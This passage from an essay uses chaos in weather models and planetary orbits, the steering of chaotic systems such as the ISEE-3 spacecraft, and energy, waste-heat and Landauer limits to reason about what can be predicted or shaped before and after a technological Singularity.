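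It is also unclear whether the adjusted starts were closer to the truth or just compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starts to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the original start and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from adjusting the start. A close match to past weather is therefore not enough to tell whether the original error came from the start or the model.

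Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. The new starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent instead of 79, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14 per cent to 21. This suggests that much of the original improvement was specific to GraphCast. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because they can't separate real corrections to the starting conditions from fitting to the model.

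Models of this type also lack the fast error growth that Lorenz's 1969 argument depends on. Palmer describes a test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial errors a thousand times smaller. The smallest errors then grew rapidly in models built on physical equations, but not in Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compared four newer machine-learning models with a physical one and found that they also reproduce this rapid early growth poorly.

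In their first paper, Vonich and Hakim suggested that this might not be a defect. They argued that if small disturbances changed the weather's course within two weeks, no starting state should have let a model match the real weather for a month. This argument would be good if the match came entirely from more accurate starting states, but their second paper leaves open whether it did. The two-week limit may still be too short for the largest weather patterns.

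### What the energy input fixes

None of this uncertainty prevents anyone from estimating the Earth's temperature. Sunlight arrives at the Earth's distance from the Sun with a strength S of about 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth intercepts it as a disc of area πR², where R is the Earth's radius, but its surface has an area of 4πR², so the average over the whole surface is S/4. The Earth reflects a fraction a, about 0.30, and absorbs the rest. It loses energy almost entirely by radiating heat, and a body at absolute temperature T radiates about σT⁴ per square metre, where σ is a physical constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. When gains and losses are equal:

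S(1 − a)/4 = σT⁴

The left-hand side comes to about 238 watts per square metre, which gives a T of about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C.

This is the temperature at which the Earth as a whole radiates to space. The ground is about 33 degrees warmer on average, because greenhouse gases absorb much of the heat it gives off, and most of the heat that reaches space comes from colder air higher up.

The balance restores itself. At 260 K the Earth would radiate about 259 watts per square metre, more than it absorbs, and would cool. At 250 K it would radiate about 221 and would warm. The calculation includes no winds, storms or fronts, so the result is the same for any pattern of weather that reflects the same share of sunlight. Clouds and snow alter that share, a, but the effect on T is modest. An increase in a from 0.30 to 0.31 would lower T by about 0.9 degrees.

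The energy balance rules out a year in which the Earth radiates like a body at 300 K, but it doesn't determine which of the many weather patterns consistent with 255 K will occur.

The players in the private poker game fixed the total when they sat down, but the Earth constantly takes in energy and gives it off, so its temperature is limited by the continuing supply rather than by the amount it had at some starting date. Lorenz left energy conservation out of his model for a similar reason. In a system that conserves energy, the final amount must equal the amount chosen at the start, so he could have learned nothing from it about how the system behaves in the long run.

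### Weather and climate

Nobody can say whether it will rain in Helsinki on 14 July three years from now, because the weather on a given day depends on the exact state of the atmosphere beforehand. It is still safe to predict that the city's July will be warmer than its January, because it will get far more sunlight. That seasonal difference is part of Helsinki's climate, which is the range of weather the city gets and how often it gets each kind.

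Climate forecasts can reach further ahead because forecasters don't need to know where on the attractor the atmosphere will be. Different starts lead to the same attractor, so over a long enough period they produce the same averages. Averaging also cancels much of the variation between single days. Forecasts for ranges between weather and climate can be useful too. ECMWF, the European weather centre, has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997 and monthly ones since 2004. It finds skill well beyond two weeks if forecasters carefully choose the scale of what they predict, for example by forecasting a region's average temperature for a week instead of its temperature on a single day.

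A lasting change in the input moves the whole range. If the Sun became 1 per cent brighter and the Earth reflected the same share of its light, T would rise by about 0.6 degrees, whatever the weather was when the brightening began. Similarly, raising r from 28 to 35 in the three-equation model moves the centres of both wings from Z = 27 to Z = 34, for every starting point that leads to the wings. The change is not always so orderly. Lecture notes from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describe how the model alternates between chaos and regular cycles as r increases.

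A single disturbance to the weather today will change which days are stormy next year, in a way nobody can foresee, but it will leave the climate as it was. A lasting change in the energy supply alters the climate itself, and people can partly foresee how. Vinge's initial conditions include both kinds of change. A chance meeting between two researchers is a disturbance, while a law that stays in force may act more like a continuing input. If a Singularity resembled the weather in this respect, people would do better to work on whatever will continue to act during the transition, and they would need some way to keep it in place.

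### Choosing the weather

If tiny disturbances have large effects, a tiny deliberate push might be enough to change the weather. Nobody can calculate what a single push will do beyond the prediction horizon, so Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried a series of them. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (2022), they set out to keep Lorenz's fluid on the wing where X is positive. Sawada (2024), in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, later repeated their set-up, which works as follows:

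1. One run of the model plays the part of nature. It starts on the attractor, at X = 8.20747, Y = 10.0860 and Z = 23.8632.
2. The controllers can't see its true state. They get inexact observations, which they combine with several slightly different forecasts to estimate the state.
3. They continue these forecasts further ahead to see whether any of them crosses to the other wing.
4. If some cross and others don't, the controllers use the difference between the two groups to choose a small push, and apply it to nature.
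5. They then observe again and repeat the process.

Miyoshi and Sun reported that when they forecast far enough ahead, pushes smaller than 3 per cent of the observation error kept the fluid on the chosen wing. Such small pushes are enough because the instability amplifies them. The controllers only have to predict the next crossing, and each new observation corrects their estimate before the error has grown much.

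This is feedback correction, which engineers also use to keep some spacecraft on unstable orbits. The controllers can choose only which wing the fluid stays in. It still moves irregularly within that wing, and it will eventually cross to the other if the pushes stop.

The experiment was also unusually favourable to control. The forecasts used exactly the same equations as nature, there were only three variables, and a push took effect at once. Sawada calculated the push with the same method that estimates the state. He found that this worked without artificially widening the spread of the forecasts. He had to widen it for Miyoshi and Sun's version, probably because that version needs some forecasts that cross and some that don't.

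*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) noted that all such experiments had so far used toy models, and applied Sawada's method to a simulated tropical cyclone, apparently for the first time. It also criticised earlier simulations of weakening cyclones for treating one run without intervention as the truth, even beyond the period that could have been predicted. Outside a simulation, nobody can observe what a storm would have done without the intervention. By August 2026, *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) could cite several more methods, including one for suppressing extremes in a single area of a chaotic flow.

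### From air to societies

Applying this to a Singularity is an argument by analogy, because nobody knows the equations of motion for a society. Nobody can therefore calculate a society's Lyapunov time, simulate one 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, or find a political counterpart to the figure of 15 days. But the weather does show that a system can be unpredictable in detail and still quite predictable in other respects. The unpredictability of a superintelligence's particular actions is therefore not enough to support Clemmensen and Leitl's claim that people can know nothing about the world after a Singularity.

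People can sometimes forecast a system without knowing its equations. Lorenz noticed that in his model each peak in Z almost exactly determined the next, and that X changed sign after any peak above about 38.5. He pointed out that someone who had never seen the equations could use this pattern to make forecasts. But they would need a long record of the fluid going round the same attractor. Societies have left long records of elections, wars and financial crises, but none of a Singularity. The rules societies follow may also change. Air has always obeyed the same laws of motion, but a society that acquires printing or the internet may no longer respond as it used to.

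## The Solar System: what a conserved quantity rules out, and how a spacecraft was steered

The Earth's climate depends on a continuing supply of energy, but the planets' orbits do not. The planets move through nearly empty space with almost no friction, so together they keep nearly all their energy and angular momentum. (Angular momentum measures a body's motion around a point, and increases with its mass, speed and distance from that point.) A total fixed at the start can therefore still matter billions of years later. Astronomers also know the laws of planetary motion extremely well, so when their forecasts fail, the main cause is error in the starting measurements, whereas weather forecasts can also fail because of errors in the model.

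### A future that no measurement can pick

Isaac Newton suspected that the planets' pulls on one another would slowly add up until the system needed repair. The astronomer Laskar (2012) recounts in *Is the Solar System stable?* how mathematicians spent the next three centuries trying to prove the system stable. In 1989 he found that the planets' motion is chaotic. He averaged over the orbits and calculated how their shapes and tilts slowly change, rather than following each planet around the Sun. The averaged equations had 153,824 terms, but a computer could advance them 500 years at a time.

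The calculated Lyapunov time was about five million years. An initial error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years, and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. Because the error grows roughly tenfold every 10 million years, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 30 million years.

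Not knowing where a planet will be on its orbit is fairly harmless if the orbit stays clear of other planets' orbits. The danger comes from changes in an orbit's eccentricity, a number that is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the orbit becomes long and thin. Mercury's eccentricity is now about 0.2. According to *Chaotic diffusion in the Solar System* (2008), Mercury can meet Venus only if its eccentricity reaches about 0.75.

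In 2008 and 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated 2,501 futures of the planets, each lasting five billion years, which is about as long as the Sun has left before it swells into a red giant. The runs had very similar starting conditions, all consistent with what astronomers know about the planets today. In about 1 per cent of the runs Mercury's orbit became highly elongated. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) lists 16 collisions across all 2,501 runs: nine between Mercury and Venus, six between Mercury and the Sun, and one between Mars and the Sun.

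In one run, Mars's orbit lengthened after Mercury's, and the orbits of all four inner planets became unstable after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau then ran 201 variations of this run, and the Earth collided with another planet in 48 of them. Those collisions are less certain than the 1 per cent figure. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) reports 1,600 runs in which the Earth's orbit never became unstable, and raises the possibility that the earlier simulation had followed Mercury's close passes too coarsely.

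No measurement could identify a safe starting position for the planets. *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future* (Kaib and Raymond, 2025) used similar simulations in which each planet was shifted by at most 2 centimetres, far less than the uncertainty in its real position. Over 3.4 billion years an error grows tenfold about 340 times, so predicting the outcome would require measuring the planets' positions to hundreds of decimal places, which nobody will ever do. Moving Mercury a few centimetres today would therefore change the outcome unpredictably, without improving the odds of a safe one.

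The chance of a collision depends much more on the laws of motion than on the starting conditions. When Laskar also ran the simulations with Newton's theory of gravity alone, without general relativity, the chance rose from about 1 per cent to 60 per cent. The effect of general relativity is slight but constant, and as with the climate, such an effect can matter more than any single disturbance. Mercury's elongated orbit slowly turns, and general relativity speeds this up from 5.15 to 5.58 seconds of arc a year (a full circle is 1,296,000), which takes it further from the corresponding rate for Jupiter, 4.25. If the two rates matched, Jupiter's small pulls would reinforce one another, like pushes on a swing, and stretch Mercury's orbit.

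### A total that forbids collisions

In a planetary system one total can rule out collisions even when nobody can predict the orbits. For a given size of orbit, a planet has the most angular momentum when the orbit is circular and lies in the same flat plane as the others. **Angular momentum deficit** is the amount by which all the planets together fall short of this maximum. Laskar and Petit (2017), in *AMD-stability and the classification of planetary systems*, define it as:

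C = Σ mₖ √(μaₖ) × (1 − √(1 − eₖ²) cos iₖ)

The sum runs over the planets. For each planet, m is its mass, a is half the longest diameter of its orbit, e is the orbit's eccentricity and i is the orbit's tilt. The constant μ depends on the star's mass. If every orbit is a circle with no tilt, the bracket is zero for each planet, so C is zero. C grows as orbits become more elongated or tilted, and a heavy planet adds much more to C than a light planet whose orbit has the same size, shape and tilt.

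C stays nearly constant for the following reasons:

1. The planets can pass angular momentum to one another, but if nothing outside pulls on the system, the total can't change.
2. In the 1770s Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that, averaged over many orbits, the planets' mutual pulls change the shapes of the orbits but not their sizes.
3. If the sizes stay the same, so does the angular momentum the planets would have on flat circles.
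4. C is the difference between two amounts that stay the same, so it stays the same too.

One orbit can therefore become more elongated only if another becomes rounder or less tilted. The second step is an approximation that fails when planets pass close to each other. It can also fail when their periods are in a simple ratio such as 2 to 1, because their pulls on each other then recur at the same places and don't average out.

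A small example shows how the total rules out collisions. Suppose a star has two planets on flat orbits. The inner one has mass 1 and distance 1, the outer one has mass 2 and distance 4, and we choose units in which μ is 1. The formula becomes:

C = (1 − √(1 − e²)) + 4(1 − √(1 − e′²))

Here e belongs to the inner planet and e′ to the outer one. The inner planet's greatest distance from the star is 1 + e, and the outer planet's least distance is 4(1 − e′). They can collide only if these distances meet. Many pairs of eccentricities would make them meet, but each pair requires a certain amount of C:

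| Inner eccentricity | Outer eccentricity | Distance at which the orbits meet | C required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 1.3 | 1.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 1.9 | 1.16 |

The collision that needs the least C has both eccentricities at 0.6 and requires a C of exactly 1. Tilting the orbits would use up more of the deficit without bringing them closer. If both planets start with an eccentricity of 0.3, C is only 0.23. The inner planet could take all of it and reach an eccentricity of 0.64, but the outer orbit would then be a circle, far beyond the inner planet's reach. The orbits' starting directions and the planets' starting positions on them make no difference. However chaotically the planets shared the 0.23, they would never have enough for a collision.

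A larger total removes this protection. If the inner planet starts on a circular orbit and the outer one has an eccentricity of 0.7, C is about 1.14. A collision is then possible, but the total doesn't determine whether it will happen.

Laskar and Petit applied this test to 131 known planetary systems. In 70 of them, the deficit was too small for any two planets to collide, although in 22 of those the innermost planet might fall into its star. They needed only the planets' masses, the sizes and eccentricities of their orbits, and an assumption about the orbits' tilts, and didn't have to simulate billions of years. Because Laplace's result relies on an approximation, they only conjecture that systems that pass the test will last.

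Our inner planets fail the test. Jupiter and the other giants are so heavy that their orbits, though only slightly elongated, have a large deficit, and the four small inner planets would need only a little of it to start colliding. The conserved total therefore can't explain why the inner planets survive in 99 per cent of the simulations.

### Quantities that change slowly

The inner planets have a Lyapunov time of five million years, yet their orbits usually stay safe for a thousand times as long. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023) investigated why in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*. They used a simpler model that fixes the outer planets' motions in advance and calculates only how the inner orbits change. The model's state can change in many independent directions, and they measured how long small errors take to grow in each. The times ranged from a few million years to about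 500 million.

The very slow growth suggested that the chaos leaves some features almost untouched. To find them, Mogavero and colleagues ranked the resonances that make the orbits chaotic. A resonance here is a match between the rates at which several orbits turn or tilt, like the near match between Mercury and Jupiter. The 30 strongest resonances all leave three quantities unchanged, and only much weaker ones alter them. The first quantity resembles energy. The second is the part of the inner planets' angular momentum deficit that comes from the tilts of their orbits. The third reflects a partial separation between two pairs of planets, Mercury with Venus and the Earth with Mars.

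They checked this result by searching simulated orbits for the combinations of variables that changed least. In most runs, these closely matched the three quantities they had derived from the resonances. They also removed most of the outer planets' influence from the model, leaving a slow motion due mainly to Jupiter. One quantity then became exactly constant, the other two changed more slowly, and Mercury's orbit became much more stable. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the slowly changing quantities protect the inner planets.

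Someone who could choose the starting state would do much better to change these quantities than the planets' positions. The effect of changing a position is lost in the chaos after some tens of millions of years, but a change in a slow quantity could affect the system for hundreds of millions. Clemmensen and Hanson's dispute over whether a superintelligence would keep its first motives was partly about whether anything in a Singularity changes this slowly.

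Slow quantities can also be hard to recognise. Mogavero and colleagues had exact equations for the planets, yet they found the separation between the two pairs of planets only by applying matrix algebra to their list of resonances, and they remark that one could hardly have guessed it by eye. Anyone looking for slow quantities in a society would have to judge mostly from history, and something that has lasted may resist change or may just not have been disturbed yet.

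### When something comes in from outside

The argument for a constant deficit assumes that nothing outside the Solar System pulls on the planets. But Kaib and Raymond estimate that about 19 stars pass within one parsec (3.26 light years) of the Sun every million years. Most have no noticeable effect. In one of their simulations, a star with a quarter of the Sun's mass passed the Sun at 55 times the Earth's distance. It stretched the orbits of Uranus and Neptune, and eventually every inner planet either hit another planet or left the system.

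They first ran 1,000 simulations with a realistic series of passing stars, and five of these lost at least one planet. In an otherwise identical set, they made the stars a thousand times lighter, and only one simulation lost a planet. These numbers were too small to give a reliable rate. They then took encounters so strong that the Sun has only a 5 per cent chance of one in the next five billion years, and put one into each of 2,000 simulations. Of these, 225 lost at least one planet, or 11.25 per cent. They multiplied this by the 5 per cent chance of such an encounter and estimated the risk from passing stars at 0.56 per cent.

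Earlier estimates, which treated the Solar System as isolated, gave a risk of 0.8 to 1 per cent, so passing stars raise the total by 50 to 80 per cent. They are also the more likely cause of a disaster for the next four billion years or more, because internal instabilities usually take billions of years to develop. Pluto appeared completely safe in simulations without passing stars, but the Solar System lost it in 3.9 per cent of the runs that included them.

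A passing star can add to the deficit, and a limit based on the old total then no longer holds. The damage may take a long time to appear. In the median case, the first planet was lost 1.7 billion years after the star passed.

Some of the danger from passing stars is foreseeable even though nobody knows which stars will come. Neptune takes 1.96 times as long as Uranus to orbit the Sun. About 4 per cent of the simulated systems became unstable when a star lowered this ratio to 1.92, compared with 58 per cent when a star raised it by the same amount, to 2.00, because that put the two planets in resonance. If engineers could move planets, they could make the Solar System safer by starting Neptune further from this resonance, without predicting when stars will pass or how closely.

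### Thirteen nudges

Sensitivity to small changes can make an outcome hard to choose, but in 1994 Laskar used it to reach one he had picked in advance: a simulated collision between Mercury and Venus. He ran the planets forward for 500 million years, then made four more versions by shifting the final position by 15 metres. He continued all five for another 500 million years, kept the one in which Mercury's orbit became most elongated, stopped that run near the orbit's greatest eccentricity, and repeated the process from there. After 13 rounds, and less than 3.5 billion simulated years, Mercury's eccentricity had passed 0.9, far more than a collision requires.

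A planet has to move millions of kilometres off course to hit another, but Laskar needed only 13 nudges of 15 metres, because chaos amplified their effects. Unlike anyone working with the real planets, he knew the exact state of his simulated system and could try several nudges and keep the best. Even so, he found no collisions when he tried the method with Venus, the Earth and Mars.

### How ISEE-3 reached a comet

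Engineers can do something similar with a real spacecraft if they observe it between nudges. NASA launched ISEE-3, the International Sun-Earth Explorer 3, in August 1978 to study the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun. It circled L1, a point between the Earth and the Sun where their combined gravity lets a spacecraft keep pace with the Earth. The balance there is unstable, so a small push can send a spacecraft a long way off. According to the PDS Small Bodies Node, a data archive, ISEE-3 worked there for four years, and a visit to Comet Giacobini–Zinner was one of several options for extending its mission.

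On 10 June 1982, the spacecraft's controllers began a series of 15 small engine burns to move it towards the Moon, according to daviddarling.info's *International Cometary Explorer*. They then used the Moon's gravity to change its path. In a flyby, a spacecraft falls towards the moving Moon, swings round it, and leaves in a new direction and usually at a different speed. The flyby magnifies small differences, as a pinball bumper does, so a spacecraft that arrives slightly closer to the Moon leaves at a noticeably different angle. A small burn well before the flyby can therefore replace a large one afterwards.

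HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* reports that ISEE-3 made 37 engine manoeuvres, five lunar flybys and two close passes of the Earth in eighteen months. On the last lunar flyby, on 22 December 1983, it passed 119 kilometres above the Moon, and NASA renamed it the International Cometary Explorer. On 11 September 1985 it crossed the tail of Giacobini-Zinner about 7,900 kilometres from the nucleus and made the first measurements taken at a comet. Throughout the journey, navigators used radio signals to locate the spacecraft.

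### Why sensitivity makes steering cheap

NASA worked out ISEE-3's route largely by trial and error, according to daviddarling.info, and a general method came later. The method uses the instability to amplify small pushes, as the experiments with Lorenz's model did. If a deviation doubles at every step, a push of 1 metre becomes a shift of more than 1,000 kilometres after 20 steps, because 2²⁰ is about a million. In a stable system, the same push would fade, so a large change would need a large push.

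Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to use this property to make a chaotic system repeat itself. A chaotic attractor contains a very large number of paths that return to their starting point and then repeat. A system left alone never stays on one, because the slightest deviation grows. The method holds it there as follows:

1. The controllers choose one of the repeating paths.
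2. From observations, they work out how the system moves near that path. Deviations shrink in some directions and grow in others.
3. They also measure how the path shifts when they slightly change something they can adjust, such as a voltage.
4. They wait until the system happens to come close to the chosen path.
5. They then make a small adjustment, so that at its next return the system lands where deviations shrink and drifts towards the path by itself.
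6. They observe it again and make a new adjustment, because noise and small errors keep pushing it away.

The controllers don't need the system's equations, because a long enough record of a single measured quantity can be enough to reconstruct the motion near the path. Their model has to be accurate only near the path and until the next adjustment. But Ott and colleagues warn that the system may take a long time to come close to the path, and that noise can disturb the control. Bollt (1995), in *Controlling Chaos, Targeting, and Transport*, worked on shortening the wait through targeting, which uses small pushes to steer the system along a fast route to the desired state.

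This kind of steering needs repeated observation, because the instability magnifies mistakes as much as pushes. Suppose again that deviations double at every step, and that the controllers can measure a deviation to within 1 centimetre. If they correct the path once, at the start, they may leave an error of 1 centimetre, which grows to about 10 kilometres after 20 steps. If they measure and correct at every step, the remaining error only doubles before the next correction, so the system never gets more than 2 centimetres off course, and no correction needs to be larger than 3 centimetres.

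Setting initial conditions is like making only the first of these corrections. It requires a forecast that reaches all the way to the outcome, rather than just to the next correction. Leitl's hope of adjusting course as the Singularity approached was therefore more practical than searching for perfect initial conditions, though people would still have to notice in time where events were heading and be able to change them.

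ISEE-3's launch was a choice of initial conditions too. The spacecraft carried an engine, a radio and enough fuel, so its controllers could redirect it to a comet four years later. A good start for a Singularity might likewise leave people able to make corrections, whatever outcome they come to prefer. In a hard takeoff, they might have no time to make them, and a superintelligence might be the only one able to steer the outcome.

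## Energy supply: a limit that no starting choice removes

A superintelligence would need energy to think as well as to build. A spacecraft has a similar limit: ISEE-3 could turn towards a comet in 1982 only because it still had fuel after four years in space. In 1997 Sandberg tentatively inferred scarcity from conservation laws, but conservation alone doesn't imply scarcity. The argument needs three separate claims about energy, some better supported than others.

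### Conserved, used up and needed

The total energy of a closed system never changes. This conservation law rules out machines that make energy from nothing, but it doesn't limit how much can happen, because the total is the same whether the system is busy or idle.

Usable energy, the part that can do work, runs out. When a cup of tea cools, its heat stays in the room but spreads too thinly to reheat the tea without energy from elsewhere. According to the second law of thermodynamics, this spreading never reverses by itself. Burning coal also spreads energy out, on a larger scale. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* puts fossil fuels at 86.2 per cent of the world's primary energy supply.

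The Earth radiates almost as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun. Plants and solar panels depend on the form in which that energy arrives. Light from the Sun's hot surface can do much more work than the infrared radiation that the Earth sends back into space.

The claim that every activity needs a continuing supply of usable energy is the least secure of the three. The planets have circled the Sun for more than four billion years without fuel, and some kinds of computing might in principle need almost no energy. But a civilisation also builds things, repairs them and moves them against friction, all of which consume usable energy.

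Energy conservation is complicated in an expanding universe. Physicists derive the law by assuming that physical conditions stay the same over time, but in expanding space they change. Light travelling between distant galaxies stretches and loses energy, and nothing else clearly gains it. This makes little difference to a civilisation, because gravity keeps the Solar System and the Galaxy from expanding, and conservation works there as usual. The stretching also offers no new supply, since it reduces the light's usable energy.

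### Thirteen doublings, then thirty-one more

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, 1.7 per cent more than in 2024, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). (An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules.) This is an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 8,500 times as much. If energy use grows at a constant rate r, the time until it reaches a limit is:

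t = (1/r) ln(limit / present use)

In *Limits to economic growth*, Murphy assumes that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, a rate that is close to past growth and convenient because it multiplies use by ten every century. At that rate, energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years, when it would be roughly 10,000 times present use. If energy use doubled every year, this would take about 13 years, because 2¹³ is 8,192. Reaching the Sun's whole output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, would take 44 doublings from present use, or about 1,300 years at Murphy's rate and 44 years with yearly doubling.

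The formula has the same form as the one for the prediction horizon in weather forecasting. Just as more precise measurements add only a few days to a forecast, a much larger store of energy adds little time to exponential growth. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate the energy that people could get by fusing all the deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in the oceans. It would last about 25 billion years at the present rate of use, about 880 years if use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, and about 34 years if use doubled every year.

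Murphy gives these figures to show how absurd it is to extend past growth indefinitely. He expects energy use to level off or fall much sooner, as fossil fuels decline and populations stop growing. Growth has already slowed. At last year's rate of 1.7 per cent, energy use would take about 540 years to match the sunlight reaching the Earth.

Finite energy also rules out the most extreme version of the Singularity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a "speed explosion" in which machines design faster computers, which then speed up the designing. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers concedes that this can't continue if energy is finite.

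It would fail quite early. Suppose that the machines start with all the energy the world now uses, and that each doubling of speed doubles their energy use. The 44th doubling would need roughly the Sun's whole output, and the machines would have about seven millionths of a second to arrange it. Light travels only about two kilometres in that time. But Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so intelligence could still go far beyond the human level before it had to stop. That would be enough for Vinge's Singularity, which doesn't require anything to become infinite.

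### Waste heat

On Earth, heat would become a problem before energy ran short. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. Heat from fossil or nuclear fuel adds to the heat Earth gets from sunlight, so Earth must warm until it radiates the extra heat into space.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that this waste heat now averages about 0.04 watts per square metre over the whole surface. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts per square metre of sunlight, and the greenhouse gases that people have added have a warming effect of about 2.7, so waste heat is still negligible. With the Earth's present reflectivity, Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming becomes:

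ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1]

Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, and 288 kelvin is the average surface temperature. The table shows how much waste heat would produce three levels of warming, and how soon we would reach each level if energy use kept growing.

| Warming | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Multiple of today's | Years at 2.3% growth | Years of yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
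| 6 °C | 20 | 500 | 270 | 9 |
| 42 °C | 172 | 4,300 | 360 | 12 |
| 85 °C | 432 | 10,800 | 400 | 13 |

Balbi and Lingam take their figure of 6 degrees from ecological models in which rapid warming of that size might be enough to collapse global biodiversity. With 42 degrees of warming, the planet could start to lose its water. With 85 degrees, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water, a point Murphy also puts just over 400 years away. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, include greenhouse warming and allow 7 degrees in total. They find that 2 per cent annual economic growth would reach this limit within a few centuries at best, even with fusion power, and that any further growth would have to take place in space.

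These simple models leave out changes in clouds and ice, but exponential growth makes the dates fairly insensitive to the resulting errors. If people somehow produced only a tenth as much heat from the same energy, the dates would come a century later at Murphy's rate and a little over three years later with yearly doubling.

Solar power heats the planet less, because panels add heat only when they absorb light that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a perfectly black panel that turned all its light into power would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. Real panels add more, and a black panel with 25 per cent efficiency would add 1.2 units. A fuel-burning power station typically adds two units or more, because all the fuel's energy ends up as heat but only half or less of it becomes electricity. An Earth covered entirely in black panels would be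 about 27 degrees warmer than it is now.

Waste heat limits growth on a habitable Earth, but machines could keep working at temperatures that would kill people. If a superintelligence's industry kept growing, physics wouldn't stop it at 6 degrees. It might stop there, or move into space, if its owners or the superintelligence wanted the Earth to stay habitable. Initial conditions don't change the temperature at which people die, but whether anyone keeps the Earth below it may depend on values that people choose beforehand.

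### Growing faster than anyone can travel

Sandberg also pointed out that a rapidly growing technological society could reproduce exponentially, while its resources would grow only as the square of time (t²). He didn't explain the exponent, but it would follow if the society spread at constant speed through a flat disc of stars, which is roughly the shape of the Galaxy. If it spread through a sphere instead, the volume within reach would grow as t³.

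In both cases, the population soon outgrows its energy supply. Between the tenth and twentieth years of expansion, the disc becomes four times as large and the sphere eight times, while a population that doubles every year becomes 1,024 times as large.

Nachtrieb and Smith work out when the speed of light would make steady growth impossible. If the available power is proportional to the volume of a sphere of radius X, then growth at rate r requires the edge of the sphere to move outwards at a speed of rX/3. This reaches the speed of light, c, when:

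X = 3c/r

X is about 130 light years if energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, and 4.3 light years, roughly the distance to the nearest star, if it doubles every year. A society that doubled its energy use every year would therefore have to slow down about as soon as it was using all of the Sun's output. At Murphy's rate, a society would need the energy of the whole Milky Way about 2,400 years from now, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

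Later growth would be very slow by comparison. After expanding at the speed of light for a thousand years, a sphere would gain only about 0.3 per cent in volume each year.

Exponential reproduction is an assumption about behaviour, unlike the speed limit, which is set by physics. A lone superintelligence might never copy itself, and a group of them might agree to limit their numbers. If nobody prevents reproduction, each individual's share of energy must eventually fall. Whether anyone can prevent it probably depends on how many independent parties emerge from the transition, since even one that kept reproducing could outgrow the rest.

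### The cost of erasing a bit

A civilisation that mainly wanted to think might need much less energy than one that wanted to build. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum for one part of computing. Erasing a bit, the smallest unit of information, releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature the result is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The world's current energy use could therefore power at most about 7 × 10³³ erasures a second, and the Sun's whole output about 10⁴⁷.

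Sandberg explains the reason in *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast. Before someone resets a bit to zero, it could be a one or a zero. Resetting it removes that uncertainty from the memory, but under the second law of thermodynamics, it can't disappear altogether, so it passes into the surroundings as heat.

Colder computers can erase more bits with the same energy. At 30 kelvin, a tenth of room temperature, each erasure takes a tenth as much energy. But surfaces radiate heat in proportion to the fourth power of their temperature, so each square metre of a radiator at 30 kelvin would support only a thousandth as many erasures per second as one at room temperature. Empty space is at about 3 kelvin, so cooling can improve efficiency about a hundredfold (fewer than seven doublings) before the computer needs refrigeration, which itself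 uses energy.

A better way to save energy is to avoid erasing anything. Flipping a bit is free in principle, because flipping it again restores what was there. An AND gate, a basic component of ordinary computers, gives a one only when both its inputs are ones. If it gives a zero, nobody can tell which of three possible pairs of inputs produced it, so the gate has lost information. Charles Bennett and others showed that a program full of such operations can become a larger, **reversible** program, which works as follows:

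1. The computer keeps enough extra information at each step to undo the step.
2. When it has the answer, it copies the answer into blank memory.
3. It runs the whole program backwards, which returns the rest of its memory to the original state.

Reversible computing avoids erasing information, so in principle the calculation itself has no minimum energy requirement. In practice, the computer needs more memory, and Sandberg says its gates would have to be quite cold or run rather slowly to work well. Any real machine also makes errors, and correcting them means erasing information, which uses energy.

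Landauer's limit therefore doesn't determine how much thinking a given supply of energy allows. A superintelligence that took its time could do far more with the Sun's output than one that hurried. But if Vinge was right that competition drives the transition, a superintelligence with rivals could rarely take its time.

### How quickly an AI-driven industry could grow

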